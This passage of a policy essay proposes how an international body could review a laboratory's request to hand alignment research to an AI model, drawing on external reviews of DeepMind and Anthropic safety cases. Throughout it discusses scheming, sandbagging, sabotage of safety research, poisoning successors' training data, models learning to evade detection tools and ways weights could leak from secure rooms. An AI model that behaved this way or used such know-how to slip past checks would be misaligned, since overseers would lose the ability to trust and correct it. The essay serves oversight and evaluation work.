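Pay matters because laboratories offer experienced researchers many hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and sometimes far more. On ordinary UN salaries, the body would attract some people who believe in its mission and many who hope to impress a future employer. Forty reviewers at $500,000 each would cost $20 million a year, a small fraction of CERN's budget. The body could also bar reviewers from joining any laboratory they had reviewed until two years after they leave, but few good researchers would accept this condition unless the body kept paying them for at least part of that time.

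National AI institutes could lend staff, which would be quicker than hiring. But a government might send an intelligence officer, or ask an honest researcher to report back. UNSCOM, the commission the UN set up in 1991 to disarm Iraq, relied heavily on inspectors lent by governments. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used its inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Later that year the UN replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which employed its inspectors directly.

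Seconded reviewers should therefore join the body's own payroll for a fixed term, perhaps three years, and take no instructions from whoever sent them. The IAEA forbids its staff to take instructions from governments. This rule cannot stop a determined spy, so the body would also have to limit what each reviewer sees.

Host states will want to reject reviewers they distrust. The IAEA lets a country refuse individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran used this power to exclude several of the agency's most experienced ones. A review body could let the host state reject two reviewers per case without giving reasons, and require the board's consent for any further rejections.

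Existing institutions have different rules on nationality. The World Trade Organization normally keeps citizens of the countries in a dispute off the panel that hears it. The International Court of Justice lets a country in a case appoint a judge if none of the court's judges has its nationality. The court's approach is better for handoffs, because a ban would exclude too many of the people with the right skills. A panel of seven could include one American and one Chinese reviewer, and the other five could outvote them both.

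The body's own funding could compromise it too. If laboratories paid for each review, the body would have a reason to please them. A levy on all frontier laboratories would be safer if governments collected it and no company could stop paying after a refusal. Relying heavily on one government would be just as risky. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, and a host state that paid the same share of a review body's budget could threaten to withhold it during a difficult case. Capping each member's share at perhaps 15% and keeping a reserve large enough for a year's work would make that threat less serious.

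### Seats for independent scientists and civil society

Governments may trade approvals with one another. Independent members would have less reason to go along with such trades, and they could also speak for people whose countries have no seat. Governments already share votes with outsiders in the International Labour Organization, where governments hold half of the seats on the governing body and employers' and workers' representatives hold a quarter each.

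Suppose three of the 15 seats went to independent scientists, and the 12 governments split seven to five in favour of Larkfield. If all three scientists agreed with the majority, the application would get ten votes and pass even under a two-thirds rule. If all three disagreed, it would lose by eight votes to seven. The scientists' votes would matter most when governments were closely divided, which is when an independent opinion is most useful. The United States and China might refuse the arrangement for the same reason. If they did, the scientists should at least have the votes on the technical panel, since the board could not approve anything the panel had found inadequate.

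Choosing the scientists would be contentious, because whoever picks them could pick people with known views. National academies of science could nominate candidates, and the board could draw names by lot from those who met the conflict-of-interest rules.

The role of civil society groups is harder to decide. The list of Paris Call signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada includes four organisations, among them SaferAI and LawZero, the AI safety non-profit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Groups like these have the expertise to serve as reviewers or nominate them. Many others know a good deal about how AI affects the public but could not tell whether an alignment experiment was sound, and some have already campaigned for or against a pause. They would probably do more good as observers who could question the board and publish their objections than as voting members.

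## The evidence a laboratory must submit and how reviewers test it

If the board votes only on applications that a technical panel has found adequate, the panel needs a standard for adequacy. To justify letting its newest model choose alignment experiments and judge the results, Larkfield would have to show that the model is at least as competent and trustworthy as the people it would replace.

### Competence and trustworthiness

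Competence means being good at everything the job involves. Larkfield's researchers write code and run experiments. They also notice when a result looks too good, think of ways a conclusion could be wrong, and consider what will happen if colleagues rely on it. Redwood Research also includes skill at messy conceptual work and at making strategic decisions without quick feedback on whether they were right. It suggests matching top human experts in safety research as a reasonable target, though it admits that nobody really knows what level would be enough.

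Larkfield could leave out evidence that the AI is a good strategist, because people at the company would still decide whether to train and release the next model. But Larkfield would have to show that those people can decide well while relying on research they have mostly not checked.

Trustworthiness here means that the model is about as safe as it appears to be. Its behaviour in tests must be a good guide to its behaviour at work in every respect that matters for safety. The model need not be perfect, since human researchers also cut corners, seek their colleagues' approval and occasionally leak secrets. Trustworthiness is still much harder to check than competence, because a model shows its competence by doing good work, and a scheming model might do equally good work until it had a reason to stop.

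Both conditions must compare a team of model copies with a team of researchers, because copies of one model are more likely to share blind spots than a mixed group of people.

The comparison leaves out the option of waiting. Handing over the work might be safer than having an exhausted team skim thousands of results, but still far too dangerous. A laboratory that sees no way to slow down might reasonably choose the safer of the two. An international body exists partly to make waiting possible, so it should also ask Larkfield to estimate the absolute risk.

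Finally, Larkfield's model would help to write the safety case for its successor, and its flaws could carry over. Redwood Research hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which a first AI system that is aligned and wise enough makes the next one more so, and early flaws shrink with each generation. If the first system isn't good enough, the flaws will grow. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but not about how easy it is to reach. If Larkfield relies on self-correction, it should have to show that it works, perhaps by planting a known flaw in a small model, letting that model help to train a successor, and measuring the flaw again in the successor.

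### Testing competence

One good test of research ability is to have the model rediscover results it has never seen. Larkfield could train a version of its model without the last two years of alignment research, give it the problems that were open at the start of that period, and compare its progress with what people achieved. The reviewers would know the answers, and the test would cover long projects, which matters because a new model has no track record.

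The test is expensive because removing the research means retraining the model, which costs about $140 million for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Redwood Research points to a cheaper source of problems in unpublished work at MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, another research non-profit. This work may resemble the alignment research that is hardest to check. A model can't have read it, so reviewers could use it without retraining, at least until it leaked.

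A good score would show that the model can make progress on problems that people have solved. It would be weaker evidence about problems that people get wrong, which are the main worry in a handoff. Larkfield might also fail to remove every trace of the missing research, and the wording of a question can reveal that it has an interesting answer. The test provides almost no evidence of trustworthiness, because a scheming model would also try to do well.

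Shorter tests are cheaper, but they are becoming less useful for measuring the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that the best task-based tests of automated research in Anthropic's report had saturated, meaning they could no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one.

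Saturation is a serious problem for a company arguing that its model is too weak to be dangerous, but less so for Larkfield, which wants to show that its model is strong. Even so, top marks on day-long tasks do not show that the model can manage a research programme for months.

Redwood also suggests tasks whose answers reviewers can check but which use skills that are useful for work they can't check. Forecasting is its main example. Reviewers would take a model that had never trained on forecasting, give it a large budget and ask for its best predictions. To do well, the model would have to gather evidence, weigh conflicting methods and recognise the limits of its knowledge. Larkfield could cheat by training the model on forecasting beforehand, so reviewers would have to look at the training records.

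### Testing trustworthiness

Behavioural tests, such as honeypots, are the obvious place to start. In a honeypot, testers give the model an apparently unobserved chance to do something forbidden, such as changing the score on its own evaluation. Redwood Research expects tests like this to catch many of the cruder problems quickly and with few resources, but it does not expect them to hold up against a model that is trying to deceive the testers. Throughout its discussion of testing, Redwood assumes that developers have ruled out scheming by some other means, which a review panel can't assume.

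Redwood's more ambitious idea is to study how much a model's behaviour depends on the quality of its supervision. Suppose Larkfield trains three versions of a small model. Graders spend ten minutes on each answer from the first, an hour on each from the second, and a day on each from the third. Experts then examine all three versions as thoroughly as they can. If the first version hides many more errors than the third, Larkfield's full-sized model probably also has faults that its own graders lacked the time or knowledge to notice. If the three behave almost identically, the reviewers have some reason for confidence, but they would still have to extrapolate to work that nobody can grade well.

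Long trials would also help. Redwood notes that a trial could last a fifth as long as the period the AI would have after the handoff. If that period were five months, the trial would take one month, in which a system working 50 times as fast as a person would do about four years of human work. But people might need many months, or even years, to judge the results.

Larkfield's records of past work are more realistic than any test. Suppose people checked 3,000 of the model's results before the application and found no sabotage. If they would have recognised every case, they could be 95% confident that the model sabotages fewer than about one result in 1,000. At 1,000 results a month, that could still mean about one sabotaged result a month. The reviewers could measure the checkers' skill by planting errors in the records. If the checkers found only 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence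 limit would rise to about one result in 600.

This reasoning has two gaps. The model knew, or could guess, that people were checking its work, and after the handoff they mostly won't be. It might also sabotage research by neglecting a promising approach. Checkers would then find nothing wrong with any individual result, because the harm would come from experiments the model never proposed.

Studying a model's internals can reveal things that its behaviour doesn't, such as Mythos Preview's unstated awareness of being tested, which Anthropic found. But reviewers need a reason to trust the method. Larkfield could give several small models a secret objective and measure how often its tools detect the objective. A high success rate would be encouraging, but an objective that arose by accident in a large model might look quite different from a planted one.

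A developer can also ruin a detection tool by training against it. If Larkfield retrains the model every time the tool finds deceptive reasoning, the model may learn to reason in ways that the tool misses. Reviewers should ask which tools Larkfield used in training, and give more weight to results from any that it did not.

The last source of evidence is the training history, which includes the data, the behaviour that training rewarded and the problems that arose. Anthropic, for instance, scanned Claude Opus 4.6's training tasks for incentives to seek power. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the scan failed to run on 4% of the training environments. Anthropic staff then did a basic check that the missed environments looked no more worrying than the rest. A reviewer who saw only the summary might not have known to ask about the missed environments.

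A clean training history is weaker evidence of alignment than it sounds, because training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, as Anthropic researchers showed in October 2026. The history is probably more useful for finding reasons to doubt a model than for ruling them out.

Larkfield could also rely on monitoring, in which people or other AI systems watch what the model does and stop it before it causes harm. But several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its tests of models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. A case that depends on monitoring may therefore hold for Larkfield's current model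 but not for the next.

### The outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. It reasoned that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

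*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had contact with DeepMind only for a clarification at the start and comments on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. Later the group mapped ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify deployment.

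Many of the problems the reviewers found were in basic definitions. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.

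The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires skilled concealment. Two software failures caused large losses without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

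CrowdStrike is a strong counterexample to DeepMind's premise. Knight Capital is a weaker one, since its losses were less than half of the reviewers' own threshold. Both were accidents, so they don't show how easily a saboteur could cause harm without being caught. But they do show that one bad change in the right place can cause serious harm, and DeepMind had offered little evidence for its premise beyond an analogy with human employees.

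The reviewers found that the test results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's particular stealth tasks, but only weak support to the broader claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Two reviewers tried to put numbers on the strength of the evidence, and found that doing so helped their own thinking but that the numbers were not much help.

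The reviewers also praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument. Their review has limits, because some of them had never worked on a safety case and the team applied the standards for a deployment decision to a document that DeepMind may have meant as exploratory research. Still, six part-time outsiders with almost no private information found serious gaps in a leading company's work, which suggests that review is worth having.

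A handoff case would be harder to make than DeepMind's. DeepMind argued that Gemini was not capable enough to scheme successfully. Larkfield has to argue that its model is capable enough to replace alignment researchers, and such a model probably understands its situation and could hide an error if it wanted to. So Larkfield would need good evidence that the model doesn't want to hide errors, and DeepMind's approach was designed to avoid having to prove that.

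Barrett and colleagues also describe harm that happens in two stages. A current model could weaken a company's safety systems, either on purpose or because staff rely on it too much, and a later model could exploit the weakness. This is one of the main dangers of a handoff, and a panel would miss it if it asked only whether Larkfield's current model could cause a disaster.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

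METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, when it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In its later, more detailed reviews, METR records whether Anthropic supplied enough information for each important claim, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it. Judging these separately lets the reviewers accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it.

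In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic had listed eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe. METR agreed that five contributed little risk and mostly agreed about the other three. Two of those three are especially relevant to handoffs because they concern a model subtly underperforming on safety research and a model poisoning its successors' training data.

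METR was most doubtful about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It recorded its own view as "uncertain" because the model might have recognised that test scenarios were artificial, and because METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. To meet the trustworthiness condition, Larkfield would have to make almost the same claim about a more capable model.

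Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and its answers removed or reduced several of METR's concerns. Anthropic also disclosed that one experiment, which tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This disclosure eased one of METR's concerns but made it slightly more worried that other experiments in the report might contain undetected errors.

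The next review covered the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of its tests had become too easy for the model. One question asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

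Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR counted this as a significant problem in its original review, and Anthropic was expected to correct the report. Following up only with people who gave worrying answers could also have nudged them towards reassuring ones, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure.

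METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. Other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a risky field of research. A panel reviewing a handoff may have no such evidence, because a laboratory can hand alignment work to a model it has never released.

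In November METR reviewed Anthropic's August report with much greater access than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared almost four months after 15 July, so even a correct warning would have come late. The greater access also left some questions unsettled. In its accompanying assessment, METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

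Anthropic had the right to veto both the review of its February report and a lighter review of the August report's section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It did not block or redact either review. It also let METR say publicly that the review of the February report was under way, so a veto of that review would have been hard to hide. Even so, a review body should not give laboratories this power, because readers can't learn much from favourable reviews if a company can suppress unfavourable ones.

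These reviews also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a risk report, but had not done so for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Working through a case

The panel should first settle exactly what Larkfield is claiming. Larkfield would state which version of the model it wants to use, with which tools, on which tasks and for how long. It would also define the harm it is trying to avoid and estimate how likely that harm is. Larkfield could not change any of this during the review without resubmitting the case. If a key term is undefined, as "severe harm" was in DeepMind's case, the panel should send the case back at once. Barrett and colleagues say they could have rejected DeepMind's case early on such grounds if they had been in close contact with the company.

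The reviewers would then list the assumptions in Larkfield's argument. Larkfield should break the argument into pieces small enough for one person to check, and give the evidence and assumptions for each. For example, the claim that "the model does not sabotage research" might depend on the 3,000 checked results, which depend on the checkers' skill and on the model behaving the same way when nobody checks. Each reviewer should also write their own list of dangers before reading Larkfield's. Barrett's team recommends this order because people who have seen someone else's list find it harder to think of what is missing.

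Next, the reviewers would attack each step of the argument. Two of them could take different branches and then criticise each other's work, as Barrett's team did. A third could write the best available case against the handoff. Larkfield would reply in writing, and the panel would record which objections the reply had answered. Throughout, the reviewers should try to show that the handoff is unsafe, because Larkfield's staff have already spent months trying to show that it is safe.

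The panel can't repeat every experiment, so it should choose those whose failure would change the verdict, plus a few at random. If Larkfield's case rests heavily on one honeypot test, the reviewers should build their own version of it. The flawed side-task experiment at Anthropic is a good reason to do this even when nobody suspects dishonesty. How much the reviewers can repeat would depend on their access to the laboratory and how far they can use AI systems to help them.

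At the end, each reviewer should record a verdict before the group discusses it, to discourage people from joining the majority. The final report could rate each claim on METR's three questions. Anyone who disagrees should name the assumption they reject and the evidence that would change their mind. Suppose five of the seven reviewers accept Larkfield's case and two do not. If the two think the checkers were careless, Larkfield can repeat the checks. If they think no amount of checking could reveal this kind of sabotage, the board faces a much more serious disagreement.

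At the pace of the DeepMind review, seven people working full-time would finish one round in about two and a half weeks. Reviewing a handoff would take longer. Barrett's team worked mainly from published documents, and its steps did not include repeating experiments. Anthropic's August risk report alone is 186 pages long.

### What a pass would mean

Even a careful panel will sometimes approve a bad case. Suppose 80% of the cases laboratories submit are sound, and reviewers pass 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. Out of 100 cases, they would pass 72 of the 80 sound ones and 6 of the 20 unsound ones. So 72 of the 78 approved cases, or about 92%, would be sound.

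That is only a modest improvement on the 80% the body started with, and about one approval in 13 would be a mistake. If the cases were independent, ten approvals would have about a 55% chance of including at least one mistake. The panel would also refuse 22 cases, including eight sound ones.

All these percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on the quality of the cases submitted. The table shows the share of approved cases that are sound, assuming reviewers always pass 90% of sound cases.

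| Share of submitted cases that are sound | Reviewers pass 30% of unsound cases | Reviewers pass 15% of unsound cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 96% |
| 50% | 75% | 86% |
| 20% | 43% | 60% |

If only one case in five is sound, an approval from the less careful panel is more likely to be wrong than right. Laboratories in a close race might well submit weaker cases, so the body's approvals could become less reliable when governments most need them.

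Catching more bad cases matters more than approving more good ones. If the reviewers in the first example passed every sound case instead of 90%, the share of approvals that were sound would rise only from 92% to 93%. Requiring a second panel to approve as well would raise it from 92% to about 97% if the two panels' mistakes were unrelated. The second panel would add nothing if it made the same mistakes as the first, which is a risk because alignment researchers share many assumptions.

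The body could estimate its error rate by planting flaws in some of the cases it gives reviewers, without telling them which ones. If reviewers passed six out of 20 flawed cases, the best estimate would be 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 54%. The planted flaws would also have to resemble real ones, and the test could not cover kinds of flaws that nobody has thought of.

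A model can be safe even if the case for its safety is unsound. METR thought Anthropic had made a poor argument for a true conclusion about Opus 4.6. Many mistaken approvals might therefore do no harm, but the body would have no good way of knowing which ones.

### Whether anyone could write an adequate case today

Some alignment researchers think nobody can yet write an adequate safety case for a full handoff. Training on human approval tends to leave in place the errors that people miss, and reviewers with the same blind spots would then assess the case. Nate Soares has similar doubts about Plan A.

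The problem is worse if the model is scheming. A developer who finds a warning sign and retrains the model until the sign disappears may have removed the scheming or only the sign of it. Engineers in most fields can try a fix and see whether it works, but here the model can look the same whether it has been fixed or is still deceiving the developer.

Drawing on their experience with other dangerous technologies, Barrett and colleagues reach the related conclusion that behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision when nobody understands the system's inner workings. They attribute the gaps in DeepMind's case to the state of the whole field. Redwood Research, which is more open to handoffs, doesn't expect behavioural testing to provide high assurance either.

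Developers could proceed in small steps, with each system helping to verify a slightly more capable successor. Each step would be easier to check than one large jump to a system far beyond human ability. This plan is reasonable if the first system is honest, but taking smaller steps won't prevent a scheming system from helping to certify its successors.

Researchers can also make detection more reliable by keeping some tools out of training and using them to check whether a fix worked. This partly answers the objection about warning signs, because a model that has learned to evade one tool may not evade another that works differently. Researchers can practise on small models that they have deliberately made deceptive. But they would need to know that the tools fail in different ways, and they have to establish this on models less capable than the one under review.

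One could also object that the standard is too high, since human researchers make mistakes too and a laboratory in a race might face greater danger by keeping people in charge. Redwood says that, ideally, further increases in capability would depend on something like safety cases, with enough time at each stage, but it thinks this unlikely. It expects that developers may have to hand over the work once that looks better than the alternatives, even if it remains extremely risky. That might be good advice for a laboratory that cannot stop, but it is a poor reason for a review body to approve the handover, because the laboratory would be asking the body to accept a danger created largely by the race.

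Larkfield's most persuasive reply is to ask to hand over less of the work. It could probably make a good case today for letting its model fix known failures that have agreed benchmarks, if people checked a random sample of the work. It could make a weaker but perhaps adequate case for letting the model choose experiments while people still judged every result. The panel should refuse the current application because the evidence available at the end of 2026 would probably not be enough to support it.

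The body should publish its evidence requirements before the first application arrives. If it refused every full handoff without explaining what would change its decision, it would be imposing a ban, and laboratories would have little reason to bring it honest cases. The requirements might include a minimum success rate at finding planted objectives with tools that the laboratory kept out of training. Some may be impossible to meet for years, but researchers would at least know what to work on.

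## Giving reviewers access to models without leaking secrets

Reviewers could not tell from a written report whether Larkfield had met requirements like these. To measure how often a tool finds planted objectives, for example, they would have to run the tool on a model. Larkfield and its government would worry about what else the reviewers might learn.

### Five kinds of secret

Model weights are the most valuable single secret. A thief who copies them can run the model anywhere and probably remove its safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 US cents. But weights are bulky, which makes them easier to guard than most secrets.

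A training method may fit on one page, and a reviewer who has understood it will still know it after the review ends. A leak would reduce Larkfield's lead over competitors. It could also make everyone less safe if it helped a more careless company catch up.

Customers' data belongs to people who never agreed to a review. Reviewers seldom need it to judge alignment research, so Larkfield can usually avoid sharing it.

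Dangerous capabilities are harder to exclude from a review, because a reviewer may discover one by accident. A model might be able to design a pathogen or find a flaw in widely used software, and attackers who learn only that the flaw exists will know where to look. National security information includes the defences of data centres and any work the model does for the armed forces. Larkfield may have no right to share this information, so the body would have to negotiate access with the host state as well as the company.

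### From reading the report to working inside the company

Each further level of access lets reviewers test more of the safety case and puts more secrets at risk.

| Access | A claim reviewers could test | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | The argument is consistent and defines its terms | Whatever Larkfield chose to include |
| Querying the model | The model refuses to falsify results when it has the chance | Dangerous answers, or enough answers to train an imitation |
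| Seeing its reasoning and training records | Training did not reward the model for hiding errors | Training methods, and perhaps some customers' data |
| Running experiments on the weights | Larkfield's tools can find a planted objective | The weights |
| Working inside the company | People really check the results they claim to check | Almost anything, including unrelated projects |

Reviewers who only read documents can send questions, but they have to know what to ask. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee describes preparing a report on several companies this way. Every question needed an obvious connection to misalignment, which ruled out open-ended requests, such as asking for a detailed description of the training process. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints and having to ask the owners whether they knew of any unlocked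 doors.

Outside evaluators usually test a model by querying it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that they often get limited access and little time. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

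A model's written reasoning can reveal a plan that its answer conceals. This reasoning is also more useful than the answers for training an imitation of the model, so companies are reluctant to show it in full, though they sometimes agree to. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, describes one such agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in December 2026, where they will see the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that is for internal use only.

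Reviewers can experiment on the weights without having a copy of them. They send a program to Larkfield, which runs it on its own machines and returns the result. Larkfield would want to read the program first, because a malicious one could hide pieces of the weights in its output. The reviewers would want some assurance that Larkfield had run their program on the right model and not altered the result.

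A reviewer has to work inside a company to find out how its staff behave. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early attempts at this kind of review. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Even inside the company, they could not query the model involved, which outside testers can normally do. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

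Charnock and colleagues argue that working on-site can be more secure than working remotely, because sensitive systems stay behind the company's physical controls. But visitors can overhear confidential information. Proposed remedies include supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take home and making them wait before joining a competitor.

Larkfield's application would require all five levels, though not for every reviewer. Two of the seven could work on-site and report to the rest, so fewer people could leak something. The other five would then depend on what those two chose to write down, so the pair should start with different views of the case.

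### Managed access in chemical weapons inspections

Managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits, has a long history in arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of almost any site in another member's territory. The site might be a drug company's plant or a military base with unrelated secrets, so the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists, and the inspectors' instruments can run in a mode that hides everything else.

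A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it withheld is unrelated to chemical weapons. This duty is probably the most useful part for a review body. Suppose Larkfield won't let reviewers read the training data for a commercial product. It would have to offer a substitute, such as letting one reviewer search the data for tasks that reward deception and report only the number. If it offered nothing, the panel could treat the claim as unproven.

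The comparison has a serious weakness, because chemical inspectors know which substances they are looking for, but nobody has a list of everything that would make a model untrustworthy. Reviewers allowed to look only for agreed signs will miss the others. The procedure is also less proven than its age suggests, because no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Routine inspections of chemical plants numbered about 240 a year before the pandemic and have their own confidentiality rules. The body could write similar rules for laboratories now, but it would be the first to try them on a handoff.

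### Secure rooms and slow connections

Secure rooms need no new technology. For its pilots, OpenAI provides the workspace and the devices, and it approves each member of Transluce's team. Britain used a more permanent arrangement for telecoms equipment. From 2010, staff with British security clearance examined the source code of the Chinese company Huawei at a centre in Oxfordshire that Huawei paid for. In 2018 the board overseeing the centre said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. Reviewers in a secure room at Larkfield could similarly be unable to confirm that the model they examined is the one in use.

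A slow connection protects the weights even if someone in the room is dishonest. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the only link out of the room carries one gigabyte a day. Copying them would take 1,000 days, and by then the model would be badly out of date. The reviewers could still send out about 170 million words a day, far more than they could write.

The thief could save time by stealing a rougher version of the weights. If the weights use 16 bits for each number, a version with 4 bits would take 250 days and might work nearly as well. The limit also has to cover every way data could leave the room. A one-terabyte memory card is the size of a fingernail, so guards would have to search people for devices.

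The same link gives training methods almost no protection. A 20-page description is about 60 kilobytes and would take about five seconds to send. Someone could also remember it. To protect methods, the body would have to rely on vetting, confidentiality agreements and showing each reviewer only what the case requires.

### Confirming a fact without revealing the data

Some checks would let reviewers confirm a claim about a model without seeing its weights. The simplest is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from a file. If a single number in the weights changes, so does the code, and any competent engineer could compare fingerprints today. But a fingerprint does not show which model is running in Larkfield's data centre, and the Huawei arrangement had the same gap.

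Confidential computing addresses this gap. A protected part of the chip runs a program on data that even the machine's operator should not be able to read, then signs a record, called an attestation, of which program ran on which file. Reviewers could use the attestation to confirm that their honeypot test ran on Larkfield's declared model and produced the reported score. Nvidia already sells AI chips with this feature. But in October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat leading versions of the technology with less than $1,000 of equipment. Larkfield would have physical access to its own servers, so inspectors would also need seals or cameras.

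A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. Larkfield would give the reviewers a proof that a model with a certain fingerprint produced a certain output, without revealing anything about the weights. Generating these proofs is slow. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. A one-terabyte model stored at 16 bits per parameter has 500 billion parameters, so a proof would take nearly ten hours at the same rate. Researchers have probably improved on this since, but the method still looks impractical for testing a frontier model thousands of times.

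Gomes favours adding hardware to AI chips to record or limit their use, but concludes that no single safeguard deals with every threat. This hardware is at an earlier stage of development. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, published in August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommended that the United States set up a consortium to develop verification technology, create places to test the hardware, and build a fully verifiable data centre. They also wanted agreed guidelines for protecting weights from theft. A body that opened in 2027 should therefore plan to use fingerprints, secure rooms and human inspectors, and treat better hardware as a later improvement.

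### How Britain confirmed a secret American finding

In December 2026 one government vouched for another's secret about AI. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't judge how quickly they told the government.

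The US National Security Agency (NSA) announced the discoveries on 2 December without giving details. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the affected algorithms and referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA.

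Britain's confirmation is some evidence for the finding, because its agency has expert cryptographers and would be embarrassed to endorse a mistake. But Whitehouse's published remarks don't show whether the agency worked through the mathematics itself or relied on the American analysis. The two countries have also shared intelligence for about 80 years. A government that distrusts both has little more reason to believe the finding than it had before Britain confirmed it.

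A review body could do better with a finding like this. Suppose the weakness lets someone forge digital signatures. Reviewers could create a new key and challenge the laboratory to forge a signature with it. Anyone could then verify the forgery without learning the method. If a full attack needed too much computing power, the reviewers could use a shorter key. But Larkfield has no equivalent way to prove that its model is trustworthy. Someone has to see the evidence and interpret it. A channel between close allies would not help a panel that includes a Chinese reviewer.

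The disclosure also gives host states a new reason to refuse access. A reviewer who can ask an unreleased model unlimited questions might use it to break a rival government's codes. To reduce this risk, the body could have reviewers work in pairs, log every question, and block topics unrelated to the application, such as cryptography. If reviewers still found a dangerous capability, they should tell the host state first. The board would need to know that the capability exists but would seldom need to know how it works.

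### Who sets the scope and who may publish

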